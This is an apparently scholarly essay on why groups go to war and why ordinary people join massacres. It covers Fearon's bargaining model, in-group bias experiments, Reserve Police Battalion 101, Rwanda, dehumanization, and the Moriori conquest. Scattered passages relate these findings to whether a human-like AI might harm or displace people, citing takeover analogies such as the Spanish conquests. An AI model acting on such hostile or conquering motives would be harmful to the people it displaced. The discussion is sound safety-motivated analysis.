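A does better to accept any share above 60 than to fight. B does better to accept any share above 20, which leaves up to 80 for A. Any split that gives A between 60 and 80 is therefore better than war for both sides. If they split the land 70–30, each gets 10 more than it could expect from fighting.

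More generally, if the prize is worth 1, A's chance of winning is *p*, and the costs of war are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, both sides would accept any split that gives A between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of this range equals the total cost of the war. If A's chance of winning rose to 90 per cent, the range would move up to between 80 and 100 per cent of the prize, but its width wouldn't change. A stronger side can demand more, but its strength alone doesn't explain why it would fight.

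The model assumes that neither side enjoys fighting, and that neither would rather gamble on winning everything than take a guaranteed share worth the same on average. It also treats each side as a single person who suffers all the harm the war does to that side. Real leaders often leave most of that harm to soldiers and civilians, which Fearon considers very important in practice. He leaves it out of the model to find out whether war could still happen if leaders suffered all the harm themselves.

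### Secrets and bluffs

War can still happen if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its own chance at 70 per cent and B puts its own at 55 per cent. They can't both be right, but A will insist on at least 60 per cent of the prize and B on at least 45 per cent, which adds up to more than the whole. Each side may have private information that makes it confident, such as a new weapon, a secret plan or a promise of help from an ally.

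Groups that disagree about their relative strength can't easily settle the matter by sharing information, because each has a reason to exaggerate. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army. Japan's leaders were willing to compromise if Russia would do the same. If they had said their forces were better than Russia supposed, Russia would have had no reason to believe them. Explaining how they planned to win might have convinced the Russians, but it would also have helped them prepare.

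One side may also misjudge how much the other wants to avoid war. Suppose A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. A thinks there is a three-in-four chance that war would harm B by 40, in which case B would rather give up all the land than fight. Otherwise war would harm B by only 10, as before. A can demand just under 80 without risking war. If it demands all 100, it has a three-in-four chance of getting 100 and a one-in-four chance of a war worth 60 to it, for an average of 90. So a rational A demands everything and accepts a one-in-four risk of war.

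B can't remove the risk by announcing that it isn't afraid to fight, because a frightened B would make the same announcement. Fearon proves that in a game of this kind such talk changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war, as long as A doesn't choose its demand at random. To convince A, B has to do something a frightened B wouldn't dare do, such as moving troops to the border, and such a move can itself start a war.

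Bluffing about resolve is well documented, but the theory fits the historical record less well on military strength. If leaders reasoned as the model assumes, they should sometimes take an opponent's refusal to back down as a sign that the opponent is stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way during a crisis. When both sides expect to win, the cause may therefore more often be ordinary misjudgement than secret information.

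### Things that won't divide

The sides may also fail to agree because they can't split what they are fighting over. In the example above, if A must have either all the land or none of it, no settlement gives A between 60 and 80. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which only one prince could hold.

Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that many disputes are over things that can't be divided. The side that gives way can take money or a concession on something else. European princes used to buy, sell and partition land, and the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. When something can't be divided, politics is often the reason. The two princes could have taken turns as king of Spain, but custom and domestic politics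 made that unworkable.

Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems, in which both sides would prefer a peaceful deal but can't trust each other to keep it. In the example of A and B, suppose they draw lots for all the land, with a 70 per cent chance that A wins. Before the draw, A can expect 70 and B can expect 30, so both prefer it to war. But if B loses, it has nothing and could still expect 20 from fighting, so the draw may only postpone the war unless someone can hold B to the result.

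### Promises that nobody can enforce

Commitment problems can cause war even when the two sides have no secrets and can divide everything. These problems are especially severe when one side is growing stronger. Suppose A and B must divide 100 in each of three rounds, and the winner of a war gets everything in all the remaining rounds. Each side still loses 10 by fighting. B has a 50 per cent chance of winning now, but only a 10 per cent chance from the second round onwards.

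If B fights immediately, it can expect 0.5 × 300 − 10 = 140. If it keeps the peace, the most A can give it in the first round is the whole 100. By the second round B is weak, and fighting for the remaining 200 would bring it only 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 10, so A needs to give it only 10 over the last two rounds together. B can therefore expect at most 110 from peace, so it attacks, even though an even split in every round would give each side 150.

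| | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| B attacks in the first round | 140 | 140 |
| A gives B the whole first round, then uses its new strength | 190 | 110 |
| Even split that someone enforces | 150 | 150 |

A would promise the even split to avoid the war. But both sides know that A would gain by breaking the promise in the second round, when B would be too weak to punish A. Because A is free to break its promise, B attacks, and A gets 140 instead of 150.

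A could avoid war by limiting its own growth. If B kept a 25 per cent chance of winning in the later rounds, it could expect 0.25 × 200 − 10 = 40 from fighting then, so A would have to leave it at least that much. B would then get 140, including the first 100, and would no longer gain by attacking. A would end up with 160, which is better than the 140 it gets from war. Fearon compares this to an old practice in European diplomacy, in which a state that had gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too. Limiting its growth works only if A can give up strength in a way that B can see and A can't easily reverse.

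B attacks because it expects peace on bad terms, not because it expects A to attack later. Germany was in a similar position in 1914. Its leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Even without attacking, Russia could have used its new strength to press harder in the Balkans, threatening the stability of Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doesn't think this fear alone caused the war, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But the fear did make them more willing to risk war.

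Land can create the same difficulty if it makes its owner stronger. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, and one of their main reasons was that they expected him to use the islands to press for more. The Winter War followed, although both sides clearly wanted to avoid it.

A large advantage in striking first can also undermine a deal, even if neither side is growing stronger. Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If A wins 85 per cent of the time when it attacks first, but only 55 per cent of the time when B does, A can expect 75 from a surprise attack and B can expect 35 from one of its own. These add up to 110, so no division of 100 can give both sides as much as they expect from attacking first. Fearon doubts that this often causes war without other problems,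 since the European powers of 1914 had lived in peace for some time with the same weapons. The advantage more plausibly leaves fewer workable deals, which makes bluffing and bad luck more likely to lead to war.

### How much depends on motives?

A and B could fight in these examples even if they had the same psychology, understood each other perfectly and took no pleasure in anyone's suffering. Each only has to care more about its own share than about the other's, as human groups usually do.

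Better motives could still prevent some of these wars. If B hated killing so much that the harm it suffered from war rose from 10 to more than 50, it would accept the bad peace. B's gentleness would then prevent the war, but B would get only 100 while A got 200. It would be better if A cared enough about B's welfare, or took enough pride in keeping promises, to honour the even split when it no longer had to. People do have such motives, but B would need good evidence that A had them, and that A's future leaders would too, before it gave up its best chance to fight.

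The model also explains how war is possible much better than it predicts when war will happen. Fearon concedes that states always have secrets and lack a world government to enforce their agreements, so neither fact explains why one dispute ends in war and another in a treaty. *War Is in the Error Term* goes further. It argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

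A model of bargaining between two calculating sides explains why a group might attack a rival it fears or whose land it wants. It is much less helpful in explaining why people kill neighbours who are no threat to them, or prisoners who have surrendered.

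## How do ordinary people come to attack another group?

A leader may order a massacre, but other people have to carry it out. Psychologists have looked for the reasons people are willing to do so in the everyday tendency to favour an in-group (the group a person counts as their own) over an out-group (any other group).

Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, tried to find out how little it takes to produce this favouritism. His *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (Scientific American, 1970) describes studies in which schoolboys of 14 and 15 guessed how many dots were on a screen, or chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. Tajfel's team then told each boy privately which group he was in, supposedly because of his answers but really at random. Each boy divided money between two others, whom he knew only by code number and group, and he could never give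 any to himself.

The boys chose from lists of paired amounts. The pairs in one list ranged from 19 points for a member of the boy's own group and 25 for a member of the other, through 13 for each, to 7 and 1. A boy who cared only about his own group's winnings would have picked 19 and 25. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, report that participants in such experiments cared more about beating the other group than about how much their own group received, though fairness also influenced them. Participants favoured their own group even when the experimenters openly assigned them to groups at random.

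These "minimal-group" experiments are highly artificial. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists present human nature, points out that Tajfel's design deprived participants of their usual reasons for giving, such as merit, need or past contact. With only the group labels to go on, they may have guessed that the experimenter wanted them to use those labels. Tajfel and Turner replied that very few participants had any idea of the hypothesis, and that those few didn't always conform to it. They also asked why such a faint hint should produce competition, when participants could as easily have taken it as a reason to be fair. Their reply is a good defence of the claim that the effect exists, but it doesn't show how large the effect is when people know more about each other.

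The effect extends beyond British schoolboys. *Minimal Group Effect* (Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas) describes a study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025) that found favouritism in all 20 countries it covered, though much more in some than in others. Experimenters have increased the bias by reminding participants of loyalty and reduced it by reminding them of equality.

The bias toward one's own group is mostly modest. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined the results of many experiments on whether people give something up to help others. On average, people were 0.32 standard deviations more cooperative with insiders than with outsiders. With a gap of that size, a person dealing with an insider will be more cooperative than a person dealing with an outsider about 59 per cent of the time. The gap was 0.19 when people simply gave money away,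 but 0.42 when each person's payoff depended on what the other did. It was also larger when both people knew that they belonged to the same group. This suggests that people favour insiders partly because they expect insiders to treat them well in return.

Resemblance also seems to help. The University of Cologne's *People like to share* (2026) reports an experiment across 25 nations in which people placed more value on the welfare of foreigners whose culture they considered similar to their own. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes that an AI resembling us would care about us, but the participants were all human, and they still cared more about some foreigners than others.

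### Favouring your own without hating outsiders

Someone who buys presents only for their own children doesn't hate other people's. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, make the distinction exact with a formula for how much a person values an outcome:

*u* = *x* + *αx*<sub>i</sub> + *γx*<sub>o</sub>

Here *x* is the person's own payoff, *x*<sub>i</sub> is an insider's and *x*<sub>o</sub> is an outsider's. The weights *α* and *γ* measure how much the person cares about the insider and the outsider, respectively. Anyone whose *γ* is smaller than their *α* favours the in-group, but only someone with a negative *γ* hates the out-group. A person with *α* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.2 would rather help an insider than an outsider, but would still give up £1 to save an outsider from losing £10.

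Many experiments can't tell these people apart, because the only way to help the in-group is to hurt the out-group. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation in intergroup conflict*, separated the two. They put players into opposing teams of three and gave each player ten tokens, worth two units of money each. A player could do three things with a token:

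- keep it, and have two units;
- put it in a pool that gave every member of the player's own team one unit;
- put it in a different pool that gave every member of the player's own team one unit and took one unit from every member of the other team.

Contributing to either pool cost the player one unit overall and gave teammates the same benefit, so the only reason to choose the harmful pool was to hurt the other team. Players contributed almost exclusively to the harmless pool. When teammates could talk beforehand, they contributed more to each other but did no more harm to their opponents. When Halevy and colleagues removed the harmless pool, players did contribute to the harmful one.

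People who don't hate outsiders may therefore hurt them for the sake of their own side. Böhm and colleagues found this among 193 supporters of the rival German football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04. They measured each fan's generosity to fellow supporters, and measured favouritism by how each fan divided money between a fellow supporter and a rival. In a game where only the harmful pool was available, fans who favoured their own side most strongly contributed more, but so did more generous fans, even after allowing for favouritism. Among 425 American Democrats and Republicans who had both pools available, generosity still predicted some contributions to the harmful pool, but it predicted contributions to the harmless one far better.

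Fear can also make people attack without hatred. In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017) gave pairs of Japanese students 1,000 yen each and 30 seconds to decide whether to press a button. Whoever pressed first lost 100 yen, but the other student lost 500 and could no longer strike back. If neither pressed, both kept all their money. In an earlier version, almost half the players attacked when both had a working button, but only one in 26 did so when the other player could not attack, so most attackers were evidently afraid of being attacked themselves. In the 2017 experiment, the students were also divided into Klee and Kandinsky groups. They attacked 19.3 per cent of the time whether the other player belonged to their own group or the other one.

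Some people do harm outsiders without any such excuse. In *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?* (Cacault et al., 2015), some participants helped their own group at the expense of a defenceless out-group, although they could have given the same help harmlessly. Laboratory experiments show that dividing people into groups is not enough to make most of them spiteful. But the experiments involve small sums and strangers who have never wronged each other, so they can't show what years of war or propaganda would do.

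### Could altruism and war have evolved together?

Parochial altruism, the willingness to make sacrifices for one's own group combined with hostility to outsiders, is hard to explain by natural selection. Someone who risks death for the group leaves fewer children on average than a neighbour who stays at home, and someone who shuns outsiders misses the benefits of trade. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) used a computer simulation to test an idea that goes back to Darwin, that parochial altruists could become more common because their groups won wars.

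The simulation contains 20 groups, each with 26 members of the same generation. Everyone is either altruistic or selfish, and either parochial or tolerant. Only parochial altruists fight, because tolerant people don't want to and selfish people won't take the risk. Every generation goes through the same steps.

1. Each group meets another. The probability that the meeting is hostile is 1 minus the product of the two groups' tolerant fractions. If 40 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B are tolerant, it is 1 − 0.4 × 0.6, or 76 per cent.
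2. If the meeting is friendly, tolerant people on both sides gain from it and parochial people gain nothing.
3. If the meeting is hostile, the probability of war equals the difference between the groups' shares of fighters. With 60 per cent fighters in A and 40 per cent in B, it is 20 per cent. Evenly matched groups don't fight.
4. War kills 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides. If the group with more fighters wins, it also kills a share of the surviving losers equal to 2.5 times the difference in fighters, which in this example is half of them. The winners' children take the empty places.
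5. Within each group, every altruist pays 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members share. The altruist gets back less than 0.001 of it.
6. People have children in proportion to their payoffs. A few children mutate, and a quarter of them move to another group.

Within any one group, then, selfish and tolerant people do best. Parochial altruists can still spread because wars mostly happen when one side has many more of them than the other. The gains from victory therefore go mainly to groups with many parochial altruists, whose children inherit the same tendencies and settle the losers' land.

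The simulated population was usually either peaceful or warlike. When it was peaceful, about 4 per cent of people were parochial altruists and 24 per cent of meetings were hostile. When it was warlike, two-thirds were parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. The population could switch between these states in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Neither altruism nor parochialism could spread without the other. This implies that our generosity and our hostility have the same origin, which is troubling for anyone who hopes to copy human kindness.

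The simulation shows only that this could have happened. Choi and Bowles say they have no evidence of genes like those in the model, and that teaching can readily redirect or override human parochialism. The warlike condition also requires that prehistoric people fought fairly often, which archaeologists dispute. *Intergroup conflicts in human evolution* (Nakao, Tamura and Nakagawa, 2022) argues that the model's assumptions don't fit the remains of several prehistoric societies in Japan, Europe and North America, or what anthropologists have recorded about relations between living groups. According to Böhm and colleagues, most scholars now find the genetic version implausible.

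Yamagishi and Mifune (2016), in *Parochial altruism*, used experiments on living people to test the theory that war shaped our instincts to help insiders and hurt outsiders. The theory predicts that people will help insiders whether or not they expect anything back, that they will pay to hurt outsiders who have done nothing to them, and that the most helpful people will also be the most aggressive. They found no laboratory support for unconditional help, mostly negative evidence on unprovoked aggression, and mixed evidence of a link between the two.

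Böhm and colleagues tested a cultural version of the theory, in which conflict changes people's attitudes within a lifetime. They worked with the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, who regularly fight neighbouring peoples. Those who lived near the border were 0.40 standard deviations more generous to other Nyangatom than those who lived several days' walk from any enemy. But they were no more biased against a hostile neighbouring people. Almost everyone in both places favoured their own side to a similar degree. In Northern Ireland, by contrast, Silva and Mace found in *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation* that people donated less to everyone, including institutions on their own side, during an outbreak of sectarian rioting.

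So the evidence that people are born with kindness and spite linked together is weak. This supports Byrnes's plan to leave out the hostile rewards, since sympathy may be separable from them. But the experiments also suggest that much of the danger would remain without spite, because fear and generosity to one's own side can each lead to attacks on outsiders.

### The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101

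The historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) is the best-known study of ordinary people who became mass murderers. It follows Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of just under 500 men from Hamburg, mostly middle-aged and working-class. Few had chosen a career in the police or the SS. On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland. Trapp was visibly distressed, and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward.

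The rest killed about 1,500 people that day. Some hid, deliberately missed, or asked to stop after the shooting began. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of the men assigned to the firing squads got out of it. Over the following 16 months, the battalion shot at least 38,000 Jews and put another 45,000 on trains to the extermination camp at Treblinka.

Browning doesn't think orders alone explain this. Trapp had given the men a way out, and no defendant in the post-war trials documented a case of severe punishment for refusing to shoot unarmed civilians. Pressure from comrades was more important. Somebody had to do the shooting, so a man who refused left an awful job to his friends and risked becoming an outcast in a foreign country. Those who refused usually said they were too weak. Saying it was wrong would have meant accusing everyone else. Some men came to enjoy killing. Most neither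 volunteered nor refused, and found the killing easier as they got used to it.

Loyalty and the wish for approval thus helped keep the men shooting. Approval Reward, which Byrnes would keep in an AI, makes people follow norms, and the norm in Battalion 101 was to do one's share of the shooting.

The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen studied the same men, but *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) argues that they killed because they believed Jews deserved to die. In Goldhagen's view, German culture had long contained an "eliminationist" hatred of Jews, and the Nazis only had to let people act on it. Goldhagen points to the men's gratuitous cruelty, the cheerful photographs some of them took, and how few accepted Trapp's offer. The book also argues that peer pressure cannot explain why a whole battalion did something most of its members opposed, because the pressure would then have favoured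 refusing.

That is a strong argument against peer pressure as a complete explanation. It is weaker if each man privately disliked the task but thought the others accepted it, because then nobody would have wanted to be the first to object. The two historians also disagree about evidence. They relied mainly on statements the men gave to prosecutors in the 1960s, when admitting to racial hatred could have made a murder conviction more likely. Goldhagen disregards the men's excuses unless other evidence supports them. Browning replied that this rule nearly guarantees Goldhagen's result, because it excludes most evidence of reluctance.

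Browning also mentions 14 men from Luxembourg who served in the battalion. They had not grown up in Germany, but they seem to have behaved much like the rest, though little testimony about them survives. People in many other countries have also committed massacres. Goldhagen is probably right that ideology mattered more than the men admitted, especially in deciding whom they were willing to kill. But it isn't plausible that only an exceptional culture can produce killers like these.

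### Neighbours in Rwanda

The Rwandan genocide involved far more civilians. In April 1994 unknown attackers shot down the president's plane, during a civil war between a government led by members of the Hutu majority and a rebel army led by members of the Tutsi minority. Hutu hardliners seized control and organised the killing of Tutsis throughout the country. In about 100 days they and their followers killed at least 500,000 people, and often-cited estimates are closer to 800,000.

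For *The Order of Genocide* (2006), the political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators in Rwandan prisons. He estimated that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part in the violence, or 14 to 17 per cent of Hutu men of working age. Like other Hutu men, they were mostly farmers and fathers with little schooling. Most interviewees described good relations with their Tutsi neighbours before 1994.

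The reason the prisoners gave most often was pressure from other Hutus. Bands of men went from house to house collecting recruits, and might fine, beat or even kill anyone who refused. Many prisoners also said they were afraid. The rebels were advancing, the president was dead, and officials told people that every Tutsi was helping the enemy. Killing a Tutsi neighbour could then look like self-defence. Prisoners have a motive to plead fear and coercion, so the interviews probably understate hatred and greed. Looters took cattle, roof tiles and land, but few prisoners named looting as their main reason.

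Other evidence of social pressure doesn't depend on killers' accounts of themselves. In *Who killed in Rwanda's genocide?* (2013), Omar McDoom mapped the households of one community and recorded which residents had joined the violence. People were more likely to have taken part if others in their household or immediate neighbourhood had. This is what one would expect if participation spread from person to person, but it doesn't prove that it did, because neighbours may also share opinions and grievances. Lee Ann Fujii's *Killing Neighbors* (2009) describes men who killed when they were in a group but helped Tutsis escape when they were alone, a pattern that a stable hatred of Tutsis would not produce.

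Local officials mattered too. In Butare, in the south, a prefect who opposed the genocide helped keep the province fairly calm for almost two weeks. Mass killing began there soon after the government dismissed him.

The radio station RTLM provides the best test of ideology's effect, because it urged listeners to attack Tutsis and only some Rwandans could hear it. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated the station's effect by comparing villages with and without good reception. Rwanda's hills block radio signals more or less haphazardly, so the two groups of villages should otherwise be similar. Using the number of people later prosecuted in each village, he attributed about 10 per cent of participation in the genocide, or 51,000 perpetrators, to the station. Much of the effect on organised militias came through neighbouring villages, which suggests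 that listeners recruited people who had not heard the broadcasts.

Those figures imply a total of about 500,000 perpetrators, more than twice Straus's estimate, partly because the courts prosecuted people on much wider grounds. Straus has argued that RTLM was less important than many people think, because much of the countryside could not receive it and few perpetrators mentioned it as a reason for joining in. An effect of 10 per cent is roughly compatible with both views. It amounts to tens of thousands of people, but most of the participation had other causes.

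### Do killers see their victims as human?

RTLM called Tutsis *inyenzi*, or cockroaches, and Nazi propagandists compared Jews to rats and lice. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith takes such language seriously. He argues in *Less Than Human* (2011) that people have strong inhibitions against killing anyone they recognise as human, and that dehumanization overcomes them. In his view, dehumanization relies on a habit of thinking that each kind of creature has a hidden inner nature. A killer can therefore see that a victim looks, talks and weeps like a person, but still believe that the victim is subhuman inside.

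If Smith is right, the hope that human-like AI would be safe is fairly reasonable. Recognising others as fellow humans would protect them, and atrocities would happen when that recognition failed. Developers would have to build an AI that recognised us as fellow minds and could not be persuaded otherwise. That might be difficult, since propagandists have persuaded people to stop seeing members of their own species as human.

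The philosopher Kate Manne thinks that seeing people as human doesn't protect them in the way Smith supposes. In *Down Girl* (2018), Manne points out that only a human being can be a rival, a traitor, a usurper or an ungrateful subordinate. Seeing someone as human makes friendship possible, but it also makes envy, resentment and revenge possible. Killers often mock and humiliate their victims, or force them to beg, which would make little sense if they saw their victims as cockroaches. On this view, an AI that saw people as we see each other would have a reason to care about us, but also several new reasons to attack us.

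The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue in *Virtuous Violence* (2014) that most violence is morally motivated. People hurt others to punish a wrong, defend their honour, protect their group or obey a legitimate authority, and they feel that they ought to. Someone with these motives wants the victim to understand what is happening and why, which only a victim with a mind can do. If Fiske and Rai are right, a human-like conscience could cause violence as well as restrain it.

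Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham tested part of this in five experiments, reported in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (2017). In surveys, people who attributed less thought and feeling to victims were more willing to support harming them as a means to something else, as in sweatshop labour or drone strikes that also kill civilians. They were no more willing to support harm they considered deserved, such as capital punishment or drone strikes on terrorists. In other experiments, dehumanizing descriptions made participants more willing to harm a stranger for money, but no more willing to harm a stranger who had behaved immorally. When participants imagined punishing someone described as lacking human qualities, they came to see that person as more human.

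These results suggest that Smith and Manne are each right about a different kind of violence. The classic fear is that an AI would harm us as a means to an end, by taking our energy and hardware. If an AI's motives worked like the participants', recognising our minds should help prevent that kind of harm, but it would help much less if the AI thought we deserved to suffer. However, the participants only answered surveys and imagined what they would do, and real massacres usually mix the two kinds of violence. A Rwandan who killed a neighbour might have wanted the neighbour's land and also believed that the neighbour was helping the rebels.

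Later critics doubted that out-groups are denied humanity at all. In *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (2021), the psychologist Harriet Over notes that propagandists also call their targets criminals, traitors and schemers, which only humans can be. Many experiments had measured dehumanization by asking whether out-groups have distinctively human qualities, most of them pleasant. In a study the same year, Over, Florence Enock and others added unpleasant human qualities, such as jealousy and corruption. Participants thought these were more typical of the out-group than of their own group, so the earlier experiments may have measured dislike rather than dehumanization. Jeroen Vaes, Maria Paola Paladino and Nick Haslam replied that dehumanization is a matter of degree, so someone can treat a group as less human in some respects without mistaking its members for animals. Smith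 made a similar adjustment in *Making Monsters* (2021), which argues that killers see their victims as human and subhuman at once, and therefore as monstrous.

Nazi propaganda fits this mixed picture. *Dehumanization and mass violence* (Alexander Landry, Ram Orr and Kayla Mere, 2022) counted words for mental states in propaganda published between 1927 and 1945. In the years before the Holocaust, propagandists attributed less and less mental life to Jews, especially less capacity to feel. After the mass killing began, they attributed more planning and intention to them. A reader would have pictured an enemy who schemed but did not suffer. Word counts can't show what the killers believed, but they do suggest that people can recognise another group's capacity to plan without recognising its capacity to suffer, and only the capacity to suffer gives much reason for sympathy. Yudkowsky and Soares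 expect a similar split in an AI that predicts people without caring about them.

After his first shooting at Józefów, one of Browning's policemen talked to his next victims, a mother and daughter, and learned that they were Germans from Kassel. He asked his platoon leader for other work and got it. He must have known that the person he had already shot was human. He seems to have stopped because he learned that these two came from his own country.

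## What happened when one human group could displace another?

Shared ancestry did not protect the Moriori of the Chatham Islands. They and the people who invaded them in 1835 both had Polynesian ancestors, and the Moriori had a rule against killing anyone. The invaders killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest.

### The Chatham Islands, 1835

The Chathams are a small group of Pacific islands east of New Zealand. Moriori settled them some time between 1000 and 1400, according to the history agreed between the New Zealand Government and Moriori in the *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* (2020). Contact with New Zealand's main islands ended about 600 years ago, and Moriori developed their own language and way of life. The legal historian Richard Boast, in *Contextualising the Decisions of the Native Land Court* (2010), accepts that Moriori and Māori descend from the same eastern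 Polynesian stock, but thinks people who call them a single people underrate how distinct Moriori culture had become.

Moriori tradition holds that fighting and cannibalism broke out after new canoes arrived. A leader named Nunuku, who had relatives on both sides, stopped a battle and forbade killing for ever. People who quarrelled could still fight with wooden staffs, but had to stop as soon as anyone bled. Each generation renewed the rule, known as Nunuku's law. A father took the old weapons down from the altar and told his son what they had been used for, and the boy put them back. Moriori ostracised anyone known to have broken the law. Much of this comes from oral tradition, but the New Zealand Government accepts that Moriori largely kept the law for centuries, helped by plentiful food and a lack of outside threats.

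The invaders came from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, and were themselves refugees. European muskets had made wars between tribes far deadlier, and Waikato Māori had driven the two tribes from their home in Taranaki, on the west coast of the North Island. They had moved to what is now Wellington but were under threat there too, as the Waitangi Tribunal's *Te Manutukutuku* (2001) recounts. (The Tribunal investigates claims that the British Crown broke its 1840 treaty with Māori.) Some of their men had seen the Chathams from whaling ships. The tribes met and decided to take the islands. Late in 1835, about 900 people crossed in two voyages on a British ship whose crew they had forced to carry them.

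About 1,600 Moriori lived on the islands. They welcomed and fed the newcomers, as their custom required. The newcomers soon began taking the land, and killed the few people who resisted. Early in 1836 about 1,000 Moriori met to decide what to do. They outnumbered the invaders almost two to one, according to the national encyclopedia Te Ara, and some of them wanted to fight. Two elders, Torea and Tapata, urged them to obey Nunuku's law, and they chose peace. The invaders attacked as soon as the Moriori returned to their villages. Māori accounts from the 1870s put the number killed in 1835 and 1836 at about 300, or one-sixth of the population.

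The invaders may have thought Moriori were meeting to prepare for war. If so, Moriori had no way to convince them otherwise, and the attack fits Hobbes's account of how distrust leads people to strike first. But fear explains the timing of the attack better than it explains the invasion. According to the New Zealand Government, the tribes went to the Chathams partly because they expected little resistance.

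In 1870, some of the invaders explained their actions to the Native Land Court, which had to decide who owned the islands. Boast prints their evidence. Rakataau of Ngāti Mutunga testified that his people had caught all the Moriori and killed those who ran away, and that "it was in accordance with our custom". He did not accuse Moriori of doing anything wrong. The witnesses had a reason to emphasise conquest, because the court recognised ownership by conquest if the conquest happened before 1840. Still, the custom was real, and other tribes had recently used it against Ngāti Mutunga.

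Slavery on the Chathams was unusually harsh. On New Zealand's main islands, Māori conquerors often married into the defeated tribe, which strengthened their claim to its land. On the Chathams they generally refused to marry Moriori, and they forbade Moriori to marry or have children at all. Preventing births can amount to genocide under the 1948 Convention. A naturalist who visited in about 1841 described slaves with ulcerated backs and diseased lungs. For a time, owners also killed slaves on a whim, according to European accounts that the Tribunal cited and Verdon reported in the New Zealand Herald.

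Between 1,200 and 1,300 Moriori survived the first attacks, but fewer than 300 were left by 1848. The population fell by about 1,000 under slavery, three times the number killed in the conquest. European diseases caused some of the deaths under slavery, and Moriori leaders attributed many others to *kongenge*, or despair.

Widespread killing stopped soon after Māori Anglican teachers arrived in 1841. Britain annexed the islands the next year but sent no official until 1855, and slavery continued into the 1860s. Thirty Moriori elders sent the governor a petition in 1862 listing the dead by name, with two crosses beside each person the invaders had killed and eaten. In 1870 the court gave Māori more than 97 per cent of the main island. Most of the invaders had gone back to Taranaki by then, and Moriori outnumbered the Māori who remained by nearly five to one.

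Boast, who had earlier been an expert witness for Ngāti Mutunga, explains that they held on to the land because the Crown had taken nearly all their land in Taranaki. The tribe had enslaved pacifists, but within about 50 years it was also using the Chathams to supply food and money to Parihaka, a Taranaki community known for its peaceful resistance to the government.

In 2001 the Waitangi Tribunal found that the Crown could have stopped the slavery and that many Moriori had died because it did not. The government apologised in the 2020 settlement, which also provided NZ$18 million and returned eight sites. The settlement took legal effect in 2022, according to National Indigenous Times' *Pacific cultures*. About 870 adults and 860 children had registered as members of the tribe, according to Te Tari Whakatau, the government office for such settlements. Schools had once taught that Moriori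 were an inferior people who had died out. Moriori and Ngāti Mutunga still disagree about whether the invasion ended Moriori authority over the islands, according to National Indigenous Times' *Tribe accuses New Zealand crown of bias over Indigenous land claims*.

Muskets mattered in this invasion because they gave the invaders an advantage and because the wars they fuelled had made the invaders homeless. Disease mattered less and did not decide who won, and no government ordered the invasion. The invaders also enslaved people who had fed them, which muskets do not explain.

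The invaders, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, later fought each other over land and access to the whaling trade, from about 1839 to 1842. Both tribes had muskets, and one besieged the other for months, yet only a few people died. The two tribes had often intermarried, and one clan left its fort after its own side shot a relative of its leader. The invaders were therefore much gentler with opponents who were close relatives and could shoot back, though this war doesn't show whether kinship or muskets mattered more. A British company that wanted to buy land also helped by shipping the besieged tribe to safety because it expected a massacre.

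Moriori and their invaders had the same evolved motives, but Moriori had outlawed killing under Nunuku's law, while the invaders considered conquest a proper way to acquire land. An AI with human motives might resemble either group. The law did not protect Moriori from people who didn't accept it.

### Mexico and Peru

In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men seized the Inca emperor, Atahualpa. Miller and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo both cite such conquests as warnings about AI, but the Spaniards had a lot of local help.

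The Aztecs had surrounded the independent state of Tlaxcala and cut off its supplies of salt and cotton. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés at first, then joined him. At the siege of Tenochtitlan in 1521, fewer than 1,000 Spaniards fought alongside tens of thousands of indigenous allies. In Peru, a civil war between Atahualpa and his half-brother had just divided the Inca empire, and peoples whom the Incas had conquered gave the Spaniards soldiers, porters and food. The historian Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that indigenous people did not think of themselves as a single group facing foreigners. The Tlaxcalans saw the Aztecs as their old enemy, even though the two peoples spoke the same language and worshipped many of the same gods.

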